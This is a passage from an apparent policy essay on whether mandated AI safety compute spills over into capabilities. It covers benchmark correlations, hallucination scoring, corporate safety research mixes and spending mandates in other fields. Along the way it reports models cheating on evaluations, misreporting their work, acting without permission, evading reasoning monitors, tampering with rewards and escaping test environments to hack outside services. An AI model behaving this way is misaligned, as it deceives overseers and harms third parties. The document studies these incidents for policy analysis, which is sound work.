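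Running tests uses a lot of compute without improving the model, so it is an attractive way to meet a floor. One pass through MLE-bench can take 1,800 GPU-hours. Chan and colleagues repeated their main GPT-4o experiment 36 times, for a total of up to 64,800 GPU-hours. In the running example, if 5 of the 20 units moved to safety are spent on running tests, those 5 have a spillover rate close to zero.

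The rate stays there only if nobody trains on the results. R2E-Gym collected 3,321 successful attempts by a Claude model and trained other models to imitate them. A company could do the same with attempts recorded during safety tests, so these recordings need the same restriction as the research agents' logs.

Test runs are also easy to relabel as safety research. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track risk, while companies across the industry reported scores on it when they released new models, so a company could count runs it needed for a launch anyway. It could also meet the floor by running the same tests over and over. That would slow capabilities research, as the floor is meant to, but the safety team would learn almost nothing new from the later runs.

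## Reliability research, and whether it can be told apart from capabilities

Reliability research tries to stop models from inventing facts, cheating on tasks or going beyond their instructions. Companies often have two reasons to fix these faults, which make a model hard to control and hard to sell for serious work. Safety researchers want reliable models because they expect AI systems to take on more and more work that nobody can fully check, while customers want them because checking an unreliable assistant's work can take as long as doing the job themselves.

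OpenAI advertises reliability and capability together. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, the company calls Astra its most aligned model and tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence". It also reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its usual product safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

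If all work that makes a model more reliable counted toward the floor, companies could meet it with ordinary product development. A regulator would need a way to separate work that makes a model safer from work that makes it more capable in general.

### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to measure this overlap. It tests whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

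They first gave each model a single capabilities score. They collected results on 12 general tests, including MMLU and sets of mathematics problems, and put them all on the same scale. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the 12 tests along which the models differed most:

capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

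Across 26 chat models, this single capabilities score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation can range from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low.

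The table shows a selection of their results for chat models. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| What the model has to do | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognise everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoid repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
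| Give answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resist prompts written to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoid harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoid telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capabilities closely. A developer can raise its score on these by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a bias test called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric. The test's creators had included it only as a comparison for a harder version, and it correlates with capabilities at 76.8 percent.

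More capable models are almost bound to do worse on WMDP, because it gives better scores for knowing less about dangerous subjects. The negative result for sycophancy is more informative, because nothing in the scoring forces a capable model to flatter its users. Among these models, sycophancy got worse with scale, so a company could not expect to fix it just by building a bigger model.

Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave opposite answers. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, and the root-mean-square calibration error at only 20.1 percent. The Brier score has two parts:

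Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement, and lower is better for both. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. Refinement shrinks as the model's accuracy at each confidence level approaches either 0 or 100 percent. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence has a calibration error of zero and a refinement of 0.6 × 0.4, so it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always reports 100 percent confidence has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement of 0.09, so it scores 0.10. The second model scores much better despite its overconfidence because it is right more often.

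Ren and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capabilities, and to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. They ask developers not to claim a safety gain unless safety has improved relative to capabilities. They also distrust verbal arguments about which research counts as safety research, because equally plausible arguments supported opposite conclusions and predicted the correlations poorly.

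### From correlations to spillovers

A regulator could use these results to count projects towards a floor only if they aim to improve a benchmark with a low correlation, which would keep out some obvious capabilities work. But the correlations show only whether more capable models tend to score better on a safety benchmark, while the spillover rate depends on whether work to improve the safety score makes a model more capable.

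A benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can overstate or understate the spillover from a particular project. TruthfulQA's correlation is 81.2 percent, but a developer could teach a model the correct answers to the misconceptions it covers, raising the model's score without improving its other abilities. Conversely, a team trying to reduce sycophancy might invent a better way of training on human ratings, which product teams could then use for everything else, even though the sycophancy benchmark has a low correlation with capabilities.

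The sample also limits what we can conclude from the correlations. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and range from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Across such a wide range, a correlation mostly reflects differences between small and big models. It may be a poor guide to differences between frontier models of similar size, and a floor would apply to the companies that build those. OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that the relationship can also change from one release to the next. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version of Astra did worse than its predecessor.

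Hendrycks and Mazeika advise comparing the same model before and after a change, which comes closer to measuring a spillover. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often ignored rules of this kind. In work on how well image models handle corrupted pictures, for example, early measures corrected for general ability, but later studies moved away from them. That is a good reason not to rely on custom, but a regulator that decides what counts towards a floor could require the comparison.

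### False statements

A model may make a false statement because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, because it guesses without indicating uncertainty, or because it contradicts the information it has. The respective remedies are accuracy, calibration and honesty, which Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguished and which have very different spillovers.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) concentrates on guessing. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores an average of a tenth of a point by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight leading benchmarks that grade this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Developers who train and select models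 for high scores on such tests will therefore favour models that guess when unsure.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. Its developer could reduce the errors by giving it more knowledge or by training it to decline the questions where its confidence is lowest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a point off for each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
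| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Knows more | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Admits doubt | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The second model is more capable by any standard. The third makes a quarter as many false statements as the original, but its usual score is ten points lower, which would look like an alignment tax. If each error subtracts a point, the two improved models score the same. Under that rule, a model raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

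*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the third approach in training, using reinforcement learning that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know" on questions with checkable answers. Raising that reward reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy. Moderate rewards cut errors significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. By the before-and-after comparison, the direct capability spillover from this safety work is around zero or slightly negative.

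That estimate leaves out how people use the models. A lawyer may well pay more for an assistant that admits doubt, so sales could rise even as test scores fall. Performance on long tasks may also improve directly, because an agent that can tell when it is unsure can look something up or run a check before building on a mistake. An agent doing AI research would then waste less compute. Tests made of short questions can't measure this gain. In the experiments reviewed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), for example, the model gives short factual answers without looking anything up.

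If the scoring rule causes much of the guessing, changing it would be one of the least expensive improvements in AI safety. It would also do little to meet a compute floor, because changing a popular test's scoring rule uses hardly any compute.

Honesty matters more as models take actions in addition to answering questions. An agent that falsely reports having run a test doesn't lack knowledge, so making it more accurate about the world wouldn't fix the problem. The same fault contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a finished model.

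### Cheating

In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes, as models trained with RLHF can do with a reward model. As models get better at programming, they also get better at finding flaws in the programs that grade them.

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR couldn't measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test set has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the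 same basic setup. In one task, it revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
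| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which suggests how much cheating can distort a measurement of capabilities. Cheating also makes it hard to predict the capability spillover from training a model not to cheat. If Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, this training would turn some of those failures into real successes and raise its useful time horizon above 11.3 hours. Customers would get a more capable model even though the training had added no new skills. If Sol cheated because it couldn't do the tasks,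 the training wouldn't change its useful horizon and would only make its failures easier to see.

Capabilities researchers have their own reason to prevent cheating. When a model earns rewards through a loophole, the company is paying for training that teaches the loophole instead of the skill. The engineers who build training tasks will repair faulty graders with or without a floor, so a safety team that repairs one first probably saves them only a little time.

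A product team can move on once its tests and customers no longer catch the model cheating, but safety researchers still have to consider whether the model is hiding it. METR finds the open cheating it observed mildly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since that training could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

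Some evidence now supports this worry. According to OpenAI's report on the model it released in November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Research into whether good behaviour is real has a much weaker commercial payoff than research into making behaviour look good, so it probably spills over less into capabilities. An auditor could try to separate the two by asking whether a project changes the model's behaviour or tests whether a change is more than superficial.

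### Persistence and restraint

Customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult, but OpenAI described a drawback in July 2026. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, while a new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of the environment. In an internal test of training a small language model in as few steps as possible, the new model found a significant improvement to the training schedule. This persistence is useful for AI research, but it also makes an agent more likely to overstep its limits.

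The trade-off appeared again in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October. Mint reports that the model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, but sometimes acted without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

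Some of a model's restraint is a setting that a company can adjust without any research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's guide includes instructions developers can use to make it continue, stopping only for major changes of scope, decisions that belong to the user or actions that can't be undone. A more cautious setting takes more of the customer's time.

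Research on restraint can also improve this trade-off. If a company could trust a model to stay within its limits, it could train the model to be much more persistent and give it longer tasks. The gain in capabilities would come from training that the company had previously been afraid to do, or had done but been afraid to release the resulting model. A safety project could then have a large spillover even if its own methods did not improve the model's abilities.

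### When safety holds up the next model

A lack of safety can hold up capabilities research, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to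 frontier research".

A second pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training got past a filter that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and several routes to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

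These events support the strongest argument for a large spillover. Most research adds a little to progress, but work that removes an obstacle allows all the research it was blocking to continue. The running example gives a rough idea of the size. A company under the floor puts 30 units a year into capabilities research. It would lose about 2 units if two pauses lasting 25 days in total stopped all of that research. If a tenth of a unit of earlier security work would have prevented both pauses, the spillover rate of that work would be 20.

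Smaller training runs continued during the first of OpenAI's two pauses, so 2 units is too high in that respect. But including the longer wait for the largest run, and for the many projects that OpenAI had to move to more secure systems, would raise the figure.

A rate of 20 would not apply to the whole floor, because once the obstacle is gone, further work on it saves no more research time. Suppose that, of the 20 units the floor moves to safety, 0.1 prevents the pauses and the other 19.9 have the usual spillover rate of 0.2. The offset then rises from 4 units to about 6, which still leaves most of the floor's effect. If the same 0.1 prevented a six-month stoppage, it would save 15 units, and the total offset would be about 19 of the 20. How much the argument matters therefore depends on how long safety problems would otherwise delay research, and OpenAI's two pauses lasted weeks.

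Release delays have a different effect. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. That cost the company sales of its best new model, a loss through the indirect channel, but research did not have to stop. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. OpenAI also lists two other releases, GPT-6.1 Sol, a less expensive model, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

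Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. The original plan was to release it in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI presumably spent some of the extra time on such improvements, so the wait overstates the delay due to alignment.

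OpenAI had not completely solved the honesty problem either. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Evidently, a company can release a model after improving it just enough to meet the company's own standard, which may fall well short of removing the fault.

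A company that refuses to train or release an unsafe model is supposed to continue once the model is safe. If safety research really has solved the problem, the time the company regains is an expected result, although it looks like the worst kind of offset to people who support a floor in order to slow AI down. The research does damage when a fix passes the company's tests but leaves the danger in place, because capabilities research then speeds up again with little gain in safety.

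### Who pays to remove the obstacle

The natural reply is that a company will pay to solve a safety problem anyway if the problem is holding up a valuable model. OpenAI did so in 2026 with no floor in force. It increased the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models.

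Work that would have happened anyway adds no spillover, but counting it towards a floor would be relabelling, and the amount relabelled could be considerable. If half of the 30 units for capabilities research went on running models under this kind of monitoring, the monitoring would use 3 units, and the company could report them as safety compute without changing what it does.

The reply is less convincing about timing. OpenAI made most of these changes after its models had broken out. A floor in force a year earlier might have paid for some of them sooner, which could have prevented both the hack and the pauses. The spillover would then be real, and it would last until OpenAI would have done the work anyway. A company may also respond to an obstacle by relaxing its own rule, especially if a rival is about to release a similar model. If the company would likely have done that without the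 safety work, the work speeds nothing up.

Companies are also under the most commercial pressure to fix the reliability problems that would delay their next model. In October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had restarted training three weeks before the findings came out. Failing to pay outsiders to check such repairs and look for unnoticed flaws would not delay any product, so this is the kind of reliability work that a floor is most likely to add.

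## Which safety work AI companies choose when they are free to choose

A safety floor would fund outside checks of this kind only if companies chose to spend the required money on them, and steering could lead them to choose other work.

### From a fixed amount to a chosen mix

One reason to expect companies to steer required safety work toward profitable projects is that a floor, in its simplest form, fixes the amount of work but not which projects the company does. Qualifying projects differ in how much they earn the company. A better reward model can improve the next product, while a study of whether a model hides its faults may produce only bad news. A company that has to spend the resources anyway therefore gains by choosing the qualifying projects with the highest private return, even if it follows the rules and cares about safety.

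This argument applies to spillovers only if the projects with the highest private return also do the most for capabilities. That is true when the return comes from a more useful model, but it can be false when the return comes from avoiding a theft, a lawsuit or a scandal, because work that prevents those may leave the model's abilities unchanged.

Suppose all four premises hold, and three types of project count towards the floor. Their spillover rates, invented for this example, are 0.05 for studies of hidden faults, 0.2 for interpretability and 0.6 for better reward models. An even mix averages about 0.28. A company that chooses freely starts with reward models, but each further unit of that work earns it less than the last.

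Suppose interpretability becomes as attractive as the company's first choice after 8 units, so the company splits the next 12 between the two. Studies of hidden faults earn as much as the others only after 20 units in total, and from then on the company divides each new unit among all three.

| Units moved to safety | Reward models | Interpretability | Hidden faults | Average spillover rate | Net cut, free choice | Net cut, even mix |
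|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.48 | 10 | 14 |
| 35 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 0.40 | 21 | 25 |

Steering does the most harm when the floor is small, because the company can meet it entirely with its favourite projects. As the floor grows, those projects run out and the average rate falls. The rate also depends on the company's existing safety work. If all 5 units it already spends on safety go to reward models, part of the most profitable work is already done, and the rate on the next 20 units is about 0.40 instead of 0.48.

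All this depends on how quickly returns fall. Automated research agents might use a great deal of compute before the company preferred to use it for something else, and then even a large floor could stay near the highest rate.

### What companies publish

The best public evidence on what safety research companies choose when no minimum is required comes from their papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and kept papers that a company had published itself or whose first author worked there. They put each paper into the single category that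 fitted it best.

They also judged, in words rather than scores, what a company stands to gain from each kind of research through its reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table gives short versions of their judgements about usefulness, which bear most directly on spillovers.

| Research | Papers | Effect on how useful the company's models are |
|---|---|---|
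| Improving human feedback | 31 | Makes them much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through the design of better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May show how to make models more capable |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes them significantly more reliable |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May make them less capable |
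| New, safer kinds of AI system | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | None, apart from allowing wider use |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Little |
| Containing models that may be misaligned | 0 | None, apart from allowing wider use |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and each offers some benefit to products. This roughly matches what the steering argument predicts, with exceptions. Honesty would be worth a lot to customers, yet only three papers dealt with it. Interpretability had the second-most papers even though its benefits were indirect and uncertain. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote most of those papers. Some low counts have little to do with incentives.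 Containment was a very new field, and the search missed relevant Google DeepMind work on interacting systems because of its titles and first authors.

Companies can also choose the work that suits them within a category of safety research. Research on human feedback ranges from RLHF, which companies can use immediately, to debate between AI systems, which still needs years of work. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the first kind because it benefits them sooner and more reliably. Companies also have reason to develop their own evaluations before a regulator does, and they may prefer tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Setting a minimum for each category would not prevent either practice.

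In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of safety and a much larger sample. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They searched by keyword for possible safety papers, then used an OpenAI model to classify which were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. To avoid double counting, they credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

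By this count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' safety work was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias became mostly academic. Only 4 percent of corporate papers and 6 percent of university papers touched on any of a list of risks and settings that matter once people use a model, such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance.

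Universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but the gap varied by topic. On misinformation, universities published 53 papers and the companies 8. On persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour, the counts were 16 and 6. The companies published nearly as many papers as universities, 24 to 28, on hallucinations and coding errors, the faults that customers notice first. However, these numbers are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and many of the papers that mention finance or medicine are not about safety.

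Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on what they see as a preoccupation with existential risk, in which the model itself is seen as the danger. Both motives favour alignment and testing over studies of how people use a product. A company whose researchers worried only about a future catastrophe might publish a similar list of papers to one that cared only about sales, so paper counts cannot show whether commercial incentives or sincere beliefs drove the choice. Neither study measures compute, and a single large training experiment can use more of it than many papers on small models.

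### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI set its own minimum for alignment compute when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The main effort was to come from a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

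Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received close to the promised 20 percent. Its quarterly allocation was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said this shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, a second-hand figure that fits what Kahn heard.

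It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no agreed meaning. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, safety would get 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second.

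The base was also fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year from that point, the total over four years would have been 1,500 units. The pledge would have been about 5 percent of that total on the generous reading and little more than 1 percent on the other.

The purpose of the pledge also widened. In 2024, US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour it. The company answered that it would keep allocating 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Sam Altman then posted that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company", and that this was what it had promised the previous July (NDTV).

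The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute and did not reserve all the compute for one. But it dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment specifically, and described that work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Counting every kind of safety work makes the target much easier to reach, and if ordinary RLHF counts, a company might reach it without reallocating any compute.

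OpenAI named no auditor and set no accounting rule in its announcement, so Kahn's sources and Altman could both be right by their own definitions. The case is weak evidence about how companies behave under a legal floor, which would presumably include both. It shows, however, that safety work with a distant payoff can lose out inside a company that has publicly called it vital. After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing and the "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. The two executives defended the approach as a way to learn from experience, a reason many safety researchers would also accept, but it also favours the work that brings companies higher private returns.

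Even if the company had kept its pledge in full, the research might have contributed a good deal to capabilities, because the team's stated goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic moved a large number of people to safety-related work in 2026 without having promised to devote any set share of its resources to it. It disclosed the change on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, but most of the change had happened months earlier. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to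 work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic set a result to reach and let that determine the amount of labour, whereas OpenAI had promised an amount without saying what it should achieve. Exit criteria make it harder to satisfy a rule by repeating the same tests. Unlike a permanent minimum, they also allow the work to stop. Outsiders have to rely largely on each company's word. Anthropic doesn't say how many product engineers it has in total or what the criteria were.

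The company had strong reasons of its own. It had just developed a model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its old methods of controlling access. The last premise of the steering argument fails in this case. Blocking outbound traffic from a computing cluster protects the company without making its models more capable, so the private return is high and the direct spillover is close to zero. The move also slowed product development, and probably some capabilities research.

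Other work from the same months had a more mixed effect. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems ranging from rewards a model could get by cheating to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after repairs. The review was meant to prevent misaligned behaviour, but repaired tasks also teach the intended skills better, so the work both delayed capabilities research and improved it. An auditor who saw only "150 engineers" or "safety, April to June" could not tell these effects apart.

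The same post describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had expected such research to stay unattractive to companies because it could alarm the public, invite regulation and create legal liability, although they allowed that Anthropic might continue it anyway. By August 2026, the public was already alarmed, and a company could benefit from explaining how such behaviour arises. The ranking of projects by private return can therefore change within months, and a rule based on last year's neglected topics may soon be out of date.

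### What would survive a much larger floor

People who think steering does little harm can point out that commercially useful safety work is still safety work. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, and Anthropic's security work presumably made its models harder to steal, whatever the motive. If the floor is meant to produce safety rather than delay, this argument is good when the floor is small but weakens as it grows. A company will already have funded much of the useful work, so the floor adds mainly to fields where progress per unit has begun to fall. The twentieth unit spent on reward models probably improves safety less than the first unit spent on a subject no company has studied. The argument does not apply if the floor is meant to cause delay.

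Another reply is that researchers, and not only people focused on profit, decide what safety teams do. Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three companies in their study wanted to reduce large-scale risks. Their analysis leaves out such values because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of projects. Anthropic's many interpretability papers suggest that values sometimes do affect that choice.

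OpenAI's experience suggests that this influence is fragile. According to several of Kahn's accounts, the Superalignment team had more trouble getting compute after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and lost his standing in the company. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's safety staff working on artificial general intelligence had left. Artificial general intelligence is AI about as capable as a person.

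A large mandated increase would further reduce researchers' influence. Going from 5 units to 25 requires five times the safety work, and the supply of people who chose the field for its own sake can't grow that fast. The company would have to move staff from capabilities research or use AI agents, and managers would decide what the agents work on. Researchers' influence may explain the present mix of safety work, but it gives little reason to expect the same mix if the required minimum were several times today's spending.

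The objection that published papers are a biased sample of internal work holds however large or small the floor is. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep safety research private. A paper may help competitors if the method also improves capabilities, and it may help attackers if it reveals a defence. Some researchers also don't want to spend time writing papers. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Most of the work Anthropic's 150 engineers did would never appear in a count of papers.

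This bias could run in either direction. If companies withhold the safety methods that most improve their products, the papers understate how much companies steer towards such work. If they mostly withhold defences against attack, they are doing more low-spillover work than the papers suggest. Requiring companies to list the projects they count as safety work, with the compute used for each, would resolve more of this uncertainty than another survey of papers.

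A large spending floor would reduce steering by using up the most profitable projects, as in the table above, but only if the company has to start new projects. Once the most profitable ones run out, the company may find it cheaper to relabel existing work, a familiar response to spending mandates in other fields.

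## How firms have met spending mandates in other fields

The AI floors described so far are either proposals or promises a company made to itself, so evidence on how companies meet an enforced minimum must come from other fields. Economists have closely studied three such rules: a Chinese tax cut for firms that spend enough on research, an Indian law on corporate social responsibility, and an American rule on how health insurers spend their premiums.

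### China's tax cut for research

After a reform in 2008, Chinese firms that qualified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). The minimum was 6 percent for firms with annual sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for those above 200 million yuan. The firm also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

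A firm that reached the threshold paid less tax on all its profits, so the last yuan of research spending needed to reach it could save the firm far more than one yuan. A firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million would save 10 million a year in tax, a third of the 30 million it had to report as research spending.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many firms reported research spending right at 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales, and each cluster appeared only among firms of the size to which that tax-cut threshold applied. Large foreign-owned firms had their own tax break until a reform in 2008. They didn't cluster at any threshold before the reform but clustered clearly at 3 percent after it.

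The economists inferred how spending would have been distributed without the tax cut from firms too far from the thresholds to respond to it. They used this to estimate how much reported research spending had risen. In 2011, the increase was about 25 percent for large firms near the threshold, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones.

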